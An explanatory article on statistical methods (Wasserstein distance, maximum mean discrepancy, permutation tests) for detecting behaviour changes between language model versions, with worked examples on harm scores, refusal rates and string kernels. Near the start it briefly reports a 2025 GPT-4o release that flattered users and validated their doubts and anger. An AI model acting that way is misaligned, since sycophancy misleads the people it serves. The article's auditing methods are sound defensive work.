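# Distributional distances for detecting behavioral shifts between model versions

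## What does it mean to compare two model versions as distributions?

A distributional distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Researchers use such distances to find out whether a language model behaves differently from one version to another. A model version can be a checkpoint, a fine-tune, a compressed copy or the same model after a change to the software that serves it. Developers usually compare versions by a mean metric, such as accuracy or refusal rate, which averages scores over many prompts. A distributional comparison covers the full range of both versions' outputs, including the spread and extremes that an average leaves out. The most widely used measures are the Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

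Average scores can stay level, or even look good, through an update that users notice at once. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model early seemed to like it. Anthropic had a similar experience in April 2026 with its coding tool, Claude Code. The company tested a new instruction to keep answers short for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

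These failures were partly due to what the companies measured. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and a better method of comparing mathematics scores would not have made up for that. Distributional methods address a narrower problem, where the data already contain evidence of a change but averaging hides it.

### One response is a single draw

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities:

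P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature T controls how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens. The software picks a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. So the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to each prompt, and the response a user sees is one draw from it.

Repeated responses to the same prompt can differ in whether the model refuses or complies. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models and had a judge model label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, the labels for 13% to 24% of the prompts, depending on the model, varied across five random seeds. At temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, the labels for 5% to 12% still varied. Larsen attributes the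 remaining variation to inconsistent labels from the judge and, probably, to rounding differences on the GPUs. One request for copyrighted content got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones in 20 attempts across several temperatures, so a tester who asked once could have reported any of the three.

Safety testers often give a model each prompt only once, a practice that *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticizes. This is a bigger problem when comparing two versions, because both versions' responses vary randomly. If the old version refuses a request and the new one complies, the difference may come from the update or from random sampling, since the two responses are what Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, would call "single realizations".

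### From prompts to a distance

The result of a comparison holds for the prompts chosen for it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked whether commercial services were running Meta's Llama models faithfully. They detected more deviating services with coding and instruction prompts than with Wikipedia passages.

The tester then samples responses from both versions using the same temperature, maximum length, system prompt and template for wrapping the user's text. The default template for Llama 3.1 inserted the current date into every prompt. Gao and colleagues found that the services' prompt lengths did not fit this template, so they switched to one that did. Otherwise, they could have mistaken a difference in prompts for a difference in models. But a customer who wants to detect any change in a service would also want to detect a new hidden system prompt from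 the provider.

Next, each response needs a form that a computer can compare. The simplest is a behavior score, a number between 0 and 1 that a classifier or judge gives a response for one property. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) scored toxicity this way. Gao and colleagues compared the text directly by counting the positions at which two responses have the same token. Rauba and colleagues turned each response into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and measured how closely pairs of vectors point in the same direction. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used a single letter as the prompt and recorded only the probabilities of the first token. On the gateway OpenRouter, 23% of the reachable endpoints disclose these probabilities.

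This choice limits which shifts a comparison can detect. A toxicity score cannot detect that a model has begun to give wrong drug doses. Two sentences that recommend the same treatment in a different word order are far apart as strings but close together as embeddings. First-token probabilities are sensitive to very slight changes in a model's weights but carry almost no information about harm. So when Rauba and colleagues find no shift, they conclude only that their similarity measure detects none, not that the full distributions match.

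Once the responses are in comparable form, the tester computes a distance between the two samples. This distance is almost never zero, since even two batches of ten responses from the same version differ. The distance between two such batches is the noise floor. The last step is to test whether the measured distance is larger than chance alone would produce.

### Pooled and per-prompt comparison

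A tester can throw all the scores from a version into one heap and compare the heaps, or compare the versions on each prompt and then average. The results can disagree completely. Take two prompts, a homework question and a request for an insult, and suppose that each version gives the same answer every time, with these toxicity scores:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Homework question | 0 | 1 |
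| Request for an insult | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pooled scores | {0, 1} | {0, 1} |

The mean and the pooled distribution are unchanged, so every distance between the two versions' pooled distributions is zero. Yet the new version abuses a child who wants help with homework. A per-prompt comparison finds a shift of 1 on each prompt, the largest possible.

Richter and colleagues define their behavior distribution over the pool. Their test applies a function φ, learned by a small neural network, to every score and checks whether the average of φ differs between versions. In the example, the homework question contributes φ(0) − φ(1) to this difference and the insult request contributes φ(1) − φ(0), so the two cancel for any φ. Gao and colleagues avoid this cancellation by setting the similarity of two responses to zero unless they answer the same prompt. Their distance then equals the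 average of the distances on the individual prompts.

Pooling outputs across prompts can hide a difference between versions but cannot create one. If the versions behave identically on every prompt, their pools are identical too. The pooled distance can be smaller than the per-prompt average, because differences on separate prompts can cancel, but for both the Wasserstein distance and MMD it can never be larger.

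Pooling is still useful to a tester who cares about the total amount of toxic output, and it works with one response to each of thousands of prompts. A per-prompt comparison generally needs repeated sampling, because with one random response per cell, the table above could have come from an unchanged model that insults people half the time on either prompt. Gao and colleagues drew an average of ten responses per prompt in their main experiments.

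### Telling a change from chance

A two-sample test is a procedure for deciding whether two samples came from the same distribution. The null hypothesis here is that the old and new versions have the same distribution of responses to every prompt. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a distance at least as large as the one observed. It is often misread as the probability that the model is unchanged. The tester raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below a threshold chosen in advance, often 0.05. The threshold limits the false-alarm rate, so at 0.05, at most about one in twenty comparisons of a version with itself will raise an alarm. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference. It grows with the size of the shift and the number of samples, and a test with little power will usually miss a change.

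To get a p-value, the tester has to know how large the distance tends to be when nothing has changed. A permutation test works this out from the responses already in hand:

1. Compute the distance between the old and new responses on each prompt, and average over prompts. This is the observed distance.
2. For each prompt, put the responses from both versions into one pile and ignore which version wrote them.
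3. Deal each pile at random into two groups of the original sizes, and label one "old" and the other "new".
4. Recompute the average distance with the new labels.
5. Repeat the shuffle B times and count how often the shuffled distance equals or exceeds the observed one.
6. Set p = (1 + count) / (1 + B).

The test relies on exchangeability. If both versions have the same distribution, the labels carry no information, so the actual labeling is no more likely to give a large distance than any other. The added 1 in the formula counts the actual labeling as one of the possible labelings, so with 999 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

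In the two-prompt example, suppose the tester draws four responses per prompt from each version and the scores match the table every time. Each prompt's eight responses can be divided between the two versions, four each, in 70 ways, so two prompts allow 70 × 70 = 4,900 labelings. Only four of them, the real one and those that swap the groups on one or both prompts, give an average shift of 1, so the p-value is 4/4,900, or about 0.0008. A test on the pooled scores has a p-value of 1, because its observed distance is zero and every shuffle gives a distance of zero or more.

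Shuffling labels only within each prompt preserves the test's power. If labels moved freely across the whole pool, one group might by chance receive more of the homework answers and the other more of the insults. Shuffled distances would then be large for reasons unrelated to the versions, and a real shift would no longer stand out. *When Do Generalized Permutation Tests Achieve Optimal Power?* (2026) measures this loss in a simulation with two groups of units whose averages are +μ and −μ, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Shuffling across the groups gave a power of 0.43 at μ = 0, 0.21 at μ = 1 and practically zero by μ = 2.5, while shuffling within them kept power near 0.43 throughout. Both methods controlled false alarms.

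*An Empirical Comparison of Parametric and Permutation Tests for Regression Analysis* (2017) states the general rule that the design of the experiment determines how to shuffle. Gao and colleagues treat each prompt as a random draw, and the permutation variant of their test shuffles the entire pool. Even in a fully randomized design, a tester may hold the number of samples in each group fixed and shuffle within groups. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) reports that this typically raises power when the grouping predicts the outcome, as prompts surely do for toxicity.

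Instead of using permutation, a tester with unlimited access to the old version can repeatedly compare two fresh sets of its responses and record the distances, as Gao and colleagues did in their main experiments. Permutation may have less statistical power, but it needs no further responses, and responses are usually the main expense.

A tester with a limited number of samples must decide how to divide them between questions and repeated answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the uncertainty in a score into prediction noise, from different answers to one question, and data noise, from the choice of questions. Asking both versions the same questions reduces the data noise in their difference, and averaging several answers per question reduces the prediction noise. Without either step, two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems,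 must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05. Doing both lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. Wang's calculations are for averages, but per-prompt distances are subject to the same two kinds of noise. A within-prompt permutation test can establish that two versions differ on the prompts in the set. Extending that claim to other prompts requires a representative set, because sampling more answers to the same questions does not reduce the noise from the choice of questions.

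### Changed, by how much, and for the worse?

A p-value helps us judge whether anything has changed, but it's a poor guide to how much, because with enough samples a trivial shift produces a tiny p-value. To measure the size of the change, Rauba and colleagues report the distance itself as an effect size alongside the p-value. Neither number shows whether the new version is worse. The Wasserstein distance and MMD are symmetric, so if we exchange the old and new versions in the table, the distance is still 1, even though one update makes the homework helper abusive and the other stops the abuse.

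Someone has to examine what changed between the versions, and *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) automates part of that work. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and describes a difference in plain English. A blinded test then checks whether the description is accurate on prompts the model has not seen.

Developers, customers and outside auditors put different weight on these questions. A developer who fine-tunes a model already knows that it has changed. Richter and colleagues describe a team that wants warning of drastic shifts, particularly in areas the training was not meant to affect. For that team, the size and direction of a shift matter most.

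Customers who use a model through an API, an interface to a model that another company runs, often care about any change at all. A provider may substitute a compressed copy to save money or edit the system prompt without telling anyone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had missed the decline that users noticed, partly because Claude tends to correct itself after a single error (quoted in Willison, 2025).

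A regulator that has certified one version of a model needs to know whether the public is still getting that version. Like a customer, the regulator may have only API access, so it cannot inspect the weights and has to rely on sampled responses.

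## How does the Wasserstein distance compare two sets of scores, and what does it add to the average?

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It grew out of a problem posed in 1781 by the French mathematician Gaspard Monge, who asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with as little carrying as possible. When comparing two model versions, the old version's behavior scores are the pile and the new version's scores are the ditch. Other names for the distance include the earth mover's distance, Mallows' distance and the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018, *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*).

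A transport plan π states how much probability, π(x, y), moves from each old score x to each new score y. It must use up the whole old distribution and produce exactly the new one. W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W1 = min over π of Σ π(x, y) · |x − y|

W1 is in the same units as the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when every score moves from the same end of the scale to the other.

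Suppose a classifier scores responses for harm. The old version scores 0.20 every time. The new version scores 0.12 on 90% of responses and 0.92 on the other 10%. Its mean is 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.20, so a mean metric shows no change, although one response in ten is now severely harmful. To turn the old distribution into the new one, 90% of the probability has to move down by 0.08 and 10% has to move up by 0.72:

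W1 = 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072 + 0.072 = 0.144

### Computing W1 from samples

When scores lie on a line and the tester has the same number of responses from each version, the tester can find the plan with the least total distance without a search, by sorting both lists and pairing lowest with lowest, second lowest with second lowest, and so on. W1 is the mean gap between paired scores. In the example, ten responses from each version would give nine gaps of 0.08 and one of 0.72, which add up to 1.44 and average 0.144.

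Pairing scores in sorted order gives the smallest total distance because crossed moves never shorten it. A plan that moves one response from 0.1 to 0.6 and another from 0.5 to 0.2 covers a distance of 0.8. Uncrossing them, so that 0.1 goes to 0.2 and 0.5 goes to 0.6, covers 0.2. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015) use this argument in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* to prove the general formula. The pairing doesn't take into account which prompt a response came from, so W1 misses the kind of change in the homework example unless the tester sorts each prompt's scores separately.

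When the sample sizes differ, it is easier to use the cumulative distribution function (CDF). F(t) is the share of a version's scores that are at or below t. W1 is the area between the two versions' curves:

W1 = ∫ |F_old(t) − F_new(t)| dt

A cut in the scale at t = 0.15 shows why. None of the old scores lie below the cut and 90% of the new ones do, so any plan must move at least 90% of the probability across it. The same reasoning gives a minimum at every other point on the scale. Adding up these minimums gives a lower bound on the average distance any plan must move the probability, and the sorted plan achieves that bound. *Statistical Optimal Transport*, a textbook by Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) both prove the formula along these lines.

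In the example, the curves differ over two stretches of the scale:

| Scores from | to | F_old | F_new | Gap | Width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.072 |
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.072 |

Each row represents both a rectangle between the curves and a move in the transport plan. *Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy* (2025) illustrates this correspondence for the Python library SciPy. The tall, narrow rectangle represents the 90% of responses that became slightly milder, and the low, wide one represents the 10% that became much worse.

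Because W1 cannot be negative, random differences between samples push it upward and create the noise floor. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models produce random outputs, corrects for this by subtracting the average W1 of 999 random shuffles of the pooled sample. Collecting more responses also lowers the noise floor. According to Chewi and colleagues, the expected error for one-dimensional scores shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many responses roughly halve it. The error shrinks far more slowly for embeddings with many dimensions.

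### The movement that an average cancels

The mean of a 0-to-1 score is the area above its CDF, so the change in the mean is also an area between the two curves, but one with a sign:

mean_new − mean_old = ∫ (F_old(t) − F_new(t)) dt

In the example, the stretch from 0.12 to 0.20 contributes −0.072 to the difference in means and the stretch from 0.20 to 0.92 contributes +0.072, for a total of zero. W1 adds the same two areas without their signs, so it can never be smaller than the difference in means.

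Write U for the total upward movement in the sorted plan and D for the total downward movement. Then:

- W1 = U + D
- change in the mean = U − D

If the scores shift in only one direction, either U or D is zero and W1 equals the size of the change in the mean. Otherwise, W1 exceeds that change by twice the smaller of U and D. This excess is all that W1 adds to the average, and it measures the upward and downward movement that cancels out in the mean.

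Many safety regressions might not come with improvements that offset the harm in the average. Suppose the new version kept scoring 0.20 on 90% of responses and rose to 0.92 on the rest. The mean would rise by 0.072, and W1 would also be 0.072. In the original example, the average did not show the harm because most responses improved slightly, which is plausible after an update that makes a model more polite in general but breaks one of its refusals.

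Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023) prove the inequality and make a similar split in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*. They compare credit and other risk scores between demographic groups, but the mathematics applies to any two distributions of scores. Once the tester has sorted the scores, reporting U and D separately takes no extra work, and both W1 and the change in the mean can be calculated from them.

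Chewi and colleagues show that W1 is also the largest difference between the two versions' averages of f(s), where f can be any function of the score s whose slope is never steeper than 1. The score itself is one such function, and it gives the difference in means. In the example, the largest difference comes from f(s) = |s − 0.20|, the distance from the old score, which averages 0 for the old version and 0.144 for the new one. The learned function φ in Richter and colleagues' test plays a similar role.

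If W1 is 0.01, any metric that changes gradually with the score has moved by at most 0.01 times its steepest slope. This limit does not apply to the share of responses above a cutoff, because that metric jumps at the cutoff. If every score went from 0.499 to 0.501, W1 would be only 0.002, but the share above 0.5 would go from 0% to 100%.

### One threshold or all of them

Safety teams often count the responses that a classifier scores above a threshold. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) prove that for scores between 0 and 1, W1 equals the absolute difference between the two sets' shares of flagged responses, averaged over all thresholds. In the example, a threshold between 0.12 and 0.20 flags every old response and 10% of the new ones, a difference of 90 percentage points. A threshold between 0.20 and 0.92 flags no old responses and 10% of the new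 ones, a difference of 10 points. Thresholds outside these ranges show no difference. The average is 0.08 × 90 + 0.72 × 10 = 14.4 points.

Jiang and colleagues wanted a measure of fairness that would hold whichever threshold a decision-maker later chose. A tester who does not yet know what score should count as harmful has the same need. But a team that already treats 0.5 as the limit does not need W1 to find this regression, because the rate of harmful responses rose from 0% to 10%. That change is also easier to explain to a colleague than a distance of 0.144. Averaging over thresholds also gives weight to cutoffs that nobody would use, such as 0.15.

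### Pass/fail scores and ordered labels

Many safety evaluations record only whether the model refused or complied. With scores of 0 and 1, probability can move only between two points one unit apart, so W1 is the absolute difference between the two rates, a case that Chewi and colleagues work out. If the refusal rate falls from 90% to 85%, for example, W1 is 0.05. W1 therefore adds nothing to the mean metric on pooled pass/fail data.

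Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt can still find changes that cancel in the overall refusal rate, but W1 on each prompt is just the difference between the versions' refusal rates on that prompt.

A third label is enough to change this. Suppose a judge labels responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and the tester scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. The old version's responses split 70%, 20% and 10%, and the new version's 80%, 0% and 20%. Both means are 0.20. For ordered labels the area formula becomes a sum, which *ChronoCulture* (2026), a study of cultural awareness in language models, writes as

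W1 = Σ |F_old(aⱼ) − F_new(aⱼ)| · (aⱼ₊₁ − aⱼ)

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the scores of the labels in order. The cumulative shares are 0.7 and 0.9 for the old version and 0.8 and 0.8 for the new one, so W1 = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.10. Half of the partial answers have turned into refusals and half into full compliance. The number depends on the tester's decision to put partial compliance exactly halfway, which is a judgment about harm and not a statistical fact.

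### The same distance for a repair and a regression

W1 is symmetric because reversing a move in the plan changes neither the amount moved nor the distance. If the version with the severe responses came first and an update repaired it by bringing every score to 0.20, W1 would again be 0.144.

Splitting W1 into upward movement (U) and downward movement (D) shows the direction of a shift that runs mostly one way. It doesn't help in this example because the old and new versions have the same mean, which makes U and D equal. Both are 0.072 in the regression and in the repair. To tell the two updates apart, the tester has to look at where on the scale the movement happened. In the regression, the new version has more responses at or below every threshold between 0.20 and 0.92, while in the repair it has fewer. A plot of the two CDFs makes this easy to see.

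Another option is to measure each version's distance from a fixed target. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compared three open-weight models with answers from the World Values Survey, using 63 demographic personas from three countries. They then fine-tuned the models on the personas with the largest distances. For Bielik-11B, a Polish model, this reduced the distance by 16.8%, and all five targeted personas improved. Because the target was human answers, a smaller distance meant a closer match. But the worst-matched personas changed completely, from older Americans to older Chinese people. A distance averaged over groups, like an average score, can hide that some groups improved while others got worse.

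### Height, width and the choice of scale

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two CDFs. In the example it is 0.9, close to its maximum of 1, and it comes entirely from the 90% of responses that improved by 0.08. The severe responses make a gap of only 0.1. If they scored 0.30 instead of 0.92, or had stayed at 0.20, the statistic would still be 0.9. The statistic is sensitive to many scores moving, but it doesn't measure how far they moved.

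The Wasserstein distance (W1) is the area between the two sets' cumulative distribution curves, so it depends on both the height and the width of the gap between them. Ramdas and colleagues describe it as measuring "horizontal" discrepancies, and it is larger when scores move further. If the severe responses had stayed at 0.20, W1 would have halved to 0.072.

Cramér-von Mises statistics square the vertical gap before adding it up. One form integrates the squared gap along the scale, which in the example gives ∫ (F_old − F_new)² dt = 0.81 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 0.72 = 0.072. The severe responses account for a tenth of this total, compared with half of W1. The classical two-sample form averages the squared gap over the observed scores instead of along the scale. It depends only on the scores' ranks, so a severe response counts the same at 0.92 as at 0.30.

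Squaring the distances instead of the gaps has the opposite effect. This gives W2, the square root of the least average squared distance. In this example, W2 is √(0.9 × 0.08² + 0.1 × 0.72²) = 0.24, and the severe responses contribute 90% of the total under the root. A tester who thinks one terrible answer is worse than many slightly bad ones might prefer W2, though it also gives more influence to a judge's occasional mistakes.

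All measures that use distance along the scale depend on how the classifier expresses its score. Many classifiers can report either a probability p or its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which put responses in the same order. In log-odds, the example's W1 is 0.93 and the means are no longer equal. The new version's mean is 0.16 lower, so it looks safer. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is still 0.9, because no increasing transformation can change it. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) lists this property.

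Becker and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by stretching the parts of the scale where two groups agree and shrinking the parts where they differ. They propose replacing each score with its rank in the combined population before computing W1. For safety scores, however, ranking discards information about severity. With equal numbers of responses from both versions, the old score of 0.20 sits at the 95% mark of the combined ranking, so a severe response can rise by only 5% of the ranking, while the milder responses fall by half of it. The rank-based distance is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.455, and the severe responses contribute about 1% of it. Fixing the scorer and its scale before the comparison prevents the manipulation and keeps the information about severity.

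### Divergences and distributions that do not overlap

Total variation, Kullback-Leibler divergence and Jensen-Shannon divergence compare the probability that the two versions give to each score, and take no account of how far apart the scores are:

- Total variation is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all scores x.
- Kullback-Leibler divergence is Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)). It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if P gives any probability to a score that Q never produces.
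- Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences of P and Q from their even mixture, which keeps it between 0 and log 2, or about 0.693.

In the example the versions have no score in common, so all three are at their maximum. Moving the severe responses from 0.92 to 0.30 makes no difference to them:

| Measure | 10% of new scores at 0.92 | 10% of new scores at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
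| Change in the mean | 0 | −0.062 |
| W1 | 0.144 | 0.082 |
| W2 | 0.24 | 0.082 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cramér-von Mises, ∫ (F_old − F_new)² dt | 0.072 | 0.066 |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Kullback-Leibler, either direction | infinite | infinite |

Real classifiers give scores with many decimal places, so two finite samples may share almost no exact values even if the model has not changed. Testers can avoid this by sorting scores into bins, but the result then depends on the bins they choose. With four equal bins, the old score of 0.20 and the new score of 0.12 fall in the same bin, so total variation drops from 1 to 0.1 and Jensen-Shannon from 0.693 to 0.036. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the old version from the new is now 0.105, but it is still infinite in the other direction because the old version has no scores in the top bin.

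Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) chose W1 over Kullback-Leibler for this reason in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. They asked people and eight reasoning models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely one event was to follow from another, such as bad traffic after a highway accident. They asked each model 30 times. The models rarely used the middle of the scale, where many human answers lay. W1 was still finite, and the distances between models and people were much larger than the distance between two separate groups of people.

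For scores between 0 and 1, W1 can't exceed the total variation, because the probability that has to move equals the total variation and none of it can move further than 1. *Speak vs. Know* (2026), which compares language models' answers with known answer distributions, uses the same inequality for ordered answer options. A small total variation therefore guarantees a small W1, but total variation can also be large when many scores have moved only slightly.

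A measure that ignores how far scores move can be useful for detecting whether anything has changed. If a version that always scored 0.50 begins to split evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, W1 is only 0.01, while total variation is 1. *UnpredictaBench* reports Jensen-Shannon alongside W1 because Jensen-Shannon picks up differences in shape that distance-based measures can underweight. The paper first fits a smooth curve to each sample so that the distributions overlap, and the amount of smoothing affects the result much as bin width does.

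## How does MMD compare two sets of texts?

W1 is easy to compute for behavior scores because a tester can sort them. Texts have no such order. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies instead on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two items. If the old and new versions write the same kinds of responses, two responses from different versions should be as similar, on average, as two from the same version. MMD measures how far they fall short of that. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the formula

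MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E is an average over random draws, x and x′ are separate responses from the old version, and y and y′ are separate responses from the new one.

Suppose that a prompt has a one-token answer. The old version answers yes 90% of the time and no 10% of the time, and the new version 70% and 30%. The simplest kernel is exact match, which is 1 if two answers are the same and 0 otherwise:

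- Two old answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
- Two new answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.
- An old and a new answer match with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

The squared MMD is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

We can also get this number by comparing average features. Every valid kernel corresponds to a list of features, and k(x, y) multiplies the two items' values for each feature and adds up the results. MMD is the distance between the two versions' average features. Here the features are "is yes" and "is no". Their averages are (0.9, 0.1) for the old version and (0.7, 0.3) for the new one, so the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

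*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to check which model a provider is serving. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as different calendar apps, and records which one the model calls. With an exact-match kernel, the squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences in how often the two models choose each tool. *AgentProv* compares tool choices because a provider's hidden system prompt can change a model's wording without changing which tool it picks.

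The terms for similarity within each version make MMD sensitive to a loss of variety, which scores for individual texts can miss. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced 512 passages of web text with copies of a single passage, and two standard scores for generated text improved. Perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for another model to predict, fell from 15.14 to 6.43, and the variety of tokens within each text rose slightly. Under an exact-match kernel, the similarity within the copied set would be 1, the maximum.

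### Estimating MMD from samples

With m old responses and n new ones, the usual estimate replaces each expected value with an average over pairs:

MMD²ᵤ = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (mn)

The first two sums leave out pairs where i = j. A response is perfectly similar to itself, so including those pairs would make each version look more uniform than it is. Without them, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over repeated samples equals the true squared MMD.

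An unbiased estimate of a squared distance can be negative, even though the squared distance itself cannot. Suppose the tester draws ten answers from each version and gets nine yeses and one no both times. Within each sample, 72 of the 90 ordered pairs of separate answers match, or 0.80. Across the samples, 82 of the 100 pairs match, or 0.82. The estimate is 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.82 = −0.04. Unbiased estimates average out to the true value, so if that value is zero and random variation pushes some estimates above it, others must fall below it. A negative estimate therefore means that the samples show no sign of a difference.

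Including the self-pairs gives 0.82 + 0.82 − 1.64 = 0 here. This estimate is never negative, but it is too high on average. For two samples of ten from the same 90/10 version, it averages 0.036, nearly half the true squared MMD in the first example. The choice of estimate affects the reported size of a shift more than whether the test flags one. If the samples are the same size, a permutation test gives the same p-value for both estimates. Shuffling doesn't change the total similarity among the pooled texts, so both estimates then depend only on the similarity between the two groups.

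The amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size. A thousand responses from each version make about two million pairs, which is manageable with a simple kernel. For very large samples, Gretton and colleagues offer a faster estimate that uses each response only once but needs more data to reach the same error rate.

Papers use "MMD" for two different quantities. Gretton and colleagues use it for the distance itself, as do Wang and colleagues. In the yes/no example, that distance is √0.08, or about 0.28. Gao and colleagues use it for the squared distance, 0.08. The number of prompts can also affect the scale. If the kernel is zero for responses to different prompts, as in Gao and colleagues' test, and there are m equally common prompts, two random responses share a prompt with probability 1/m, so the formula gives the average per-prompt squared MMD divided by m. Neither convention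 changes a p-value, but anyone comparing distances across papers has to check both.

### Kernels that compare strings

The kernel determines which changes MMD can detect. If its only feature is whether a response passes an automatic check, the squared MMD is the squared difference in accuracy, so the test can detect only changes that comparing mean accuracy would also detect. Gao and colleagues mention this option, then test three kernels that compare the text itself.

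**Exact match** works for answers with few possible values, but two long responses sampled at random are almost never identical. If a tester's samples contain no duplicates, all three terms of the estimate are zero, regardless of the responses' content.

The **all substrings** kernel counts partial matches between responses. For every string of tokens, it multiplies the number of times the string appears in one response by the number of times it appears in the other, then adds up the products. Two responses that share phrases get a high similarity even if the phrases occur in different places. This kernel is slow to compute, so Gao and colleagues had to cut the number of simulations for it from 100 to 20.

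**Hamming** counts the positions at which two responses have the same token, after padding the end of the shorter one. It is fast, and it needed the fewest samples to detect most of the changes that Gao and colleagues tried. But it depends on alignment, so an extra word at the start of a response shifts every later token out of position. They also tried a kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. This kernel can handle the extra word, but it was less powerful than Hamming, possibly because its value shrinks exponentially with each edit. Two responses that are 20 edits apart have a similarity of about two billionths, so the kernel behaves much like exact match.

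The Hamming kernel has a more basic limitation. Suppose the old version writes AA or BB, each half the time, and the new version writes AB or BA, each half the time. The versions never give the same response, yet their Hamming distance is zero:

| Kernel | Similarity within old | Similarity within new | Similarity across | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| All substrings | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
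| Hamming | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The features of the Hamming kernel are the tokens at each position, so their averages show how often each token occurs at each position but not which tokens occur together. Both versions have A in the first position half the time and in the second position half the time. The same could happen with drug doses if one version outputs "Adults 500 mg" or "Children 50 mg" equally often, and the other outputs "Adults 50 mg" or "Children 500 mg" equally often. If every word is one token, the Hamming kernel cannot distinguish these two versions with any number of samples.

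A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is universal, which is a stronger condition, if functions built from it can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Gretton and colleagues prove that every universal kernel is characteristic for distributions on a closed and bounded set. The exact match and all-substrings kernels are universal for texts of limited length, but the Hamming kernel is neither universal nor characteristic.

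This property guarantees that a test will find any difference given enough samples, but the number needed can be very large. Gao and colleagues chose the Hamming kernel despite its limitation because they expected compression, watermarking and fine-tuning to cause changes that usually alter how often tokens appear at particular positions. A tester who suspects a change in how parts of an answer fit together would need another kernel.

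### Gaussian kernels and the median rule

To compare meanings instead of wording, a tester can apply a Gaussian kernel to the responses' embeddings:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the embeddings x and y. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ controls how fast it falls. The similarity is 0.61 when the embeddings are a distance σ apart and 0.01 when they are 3σ apart.

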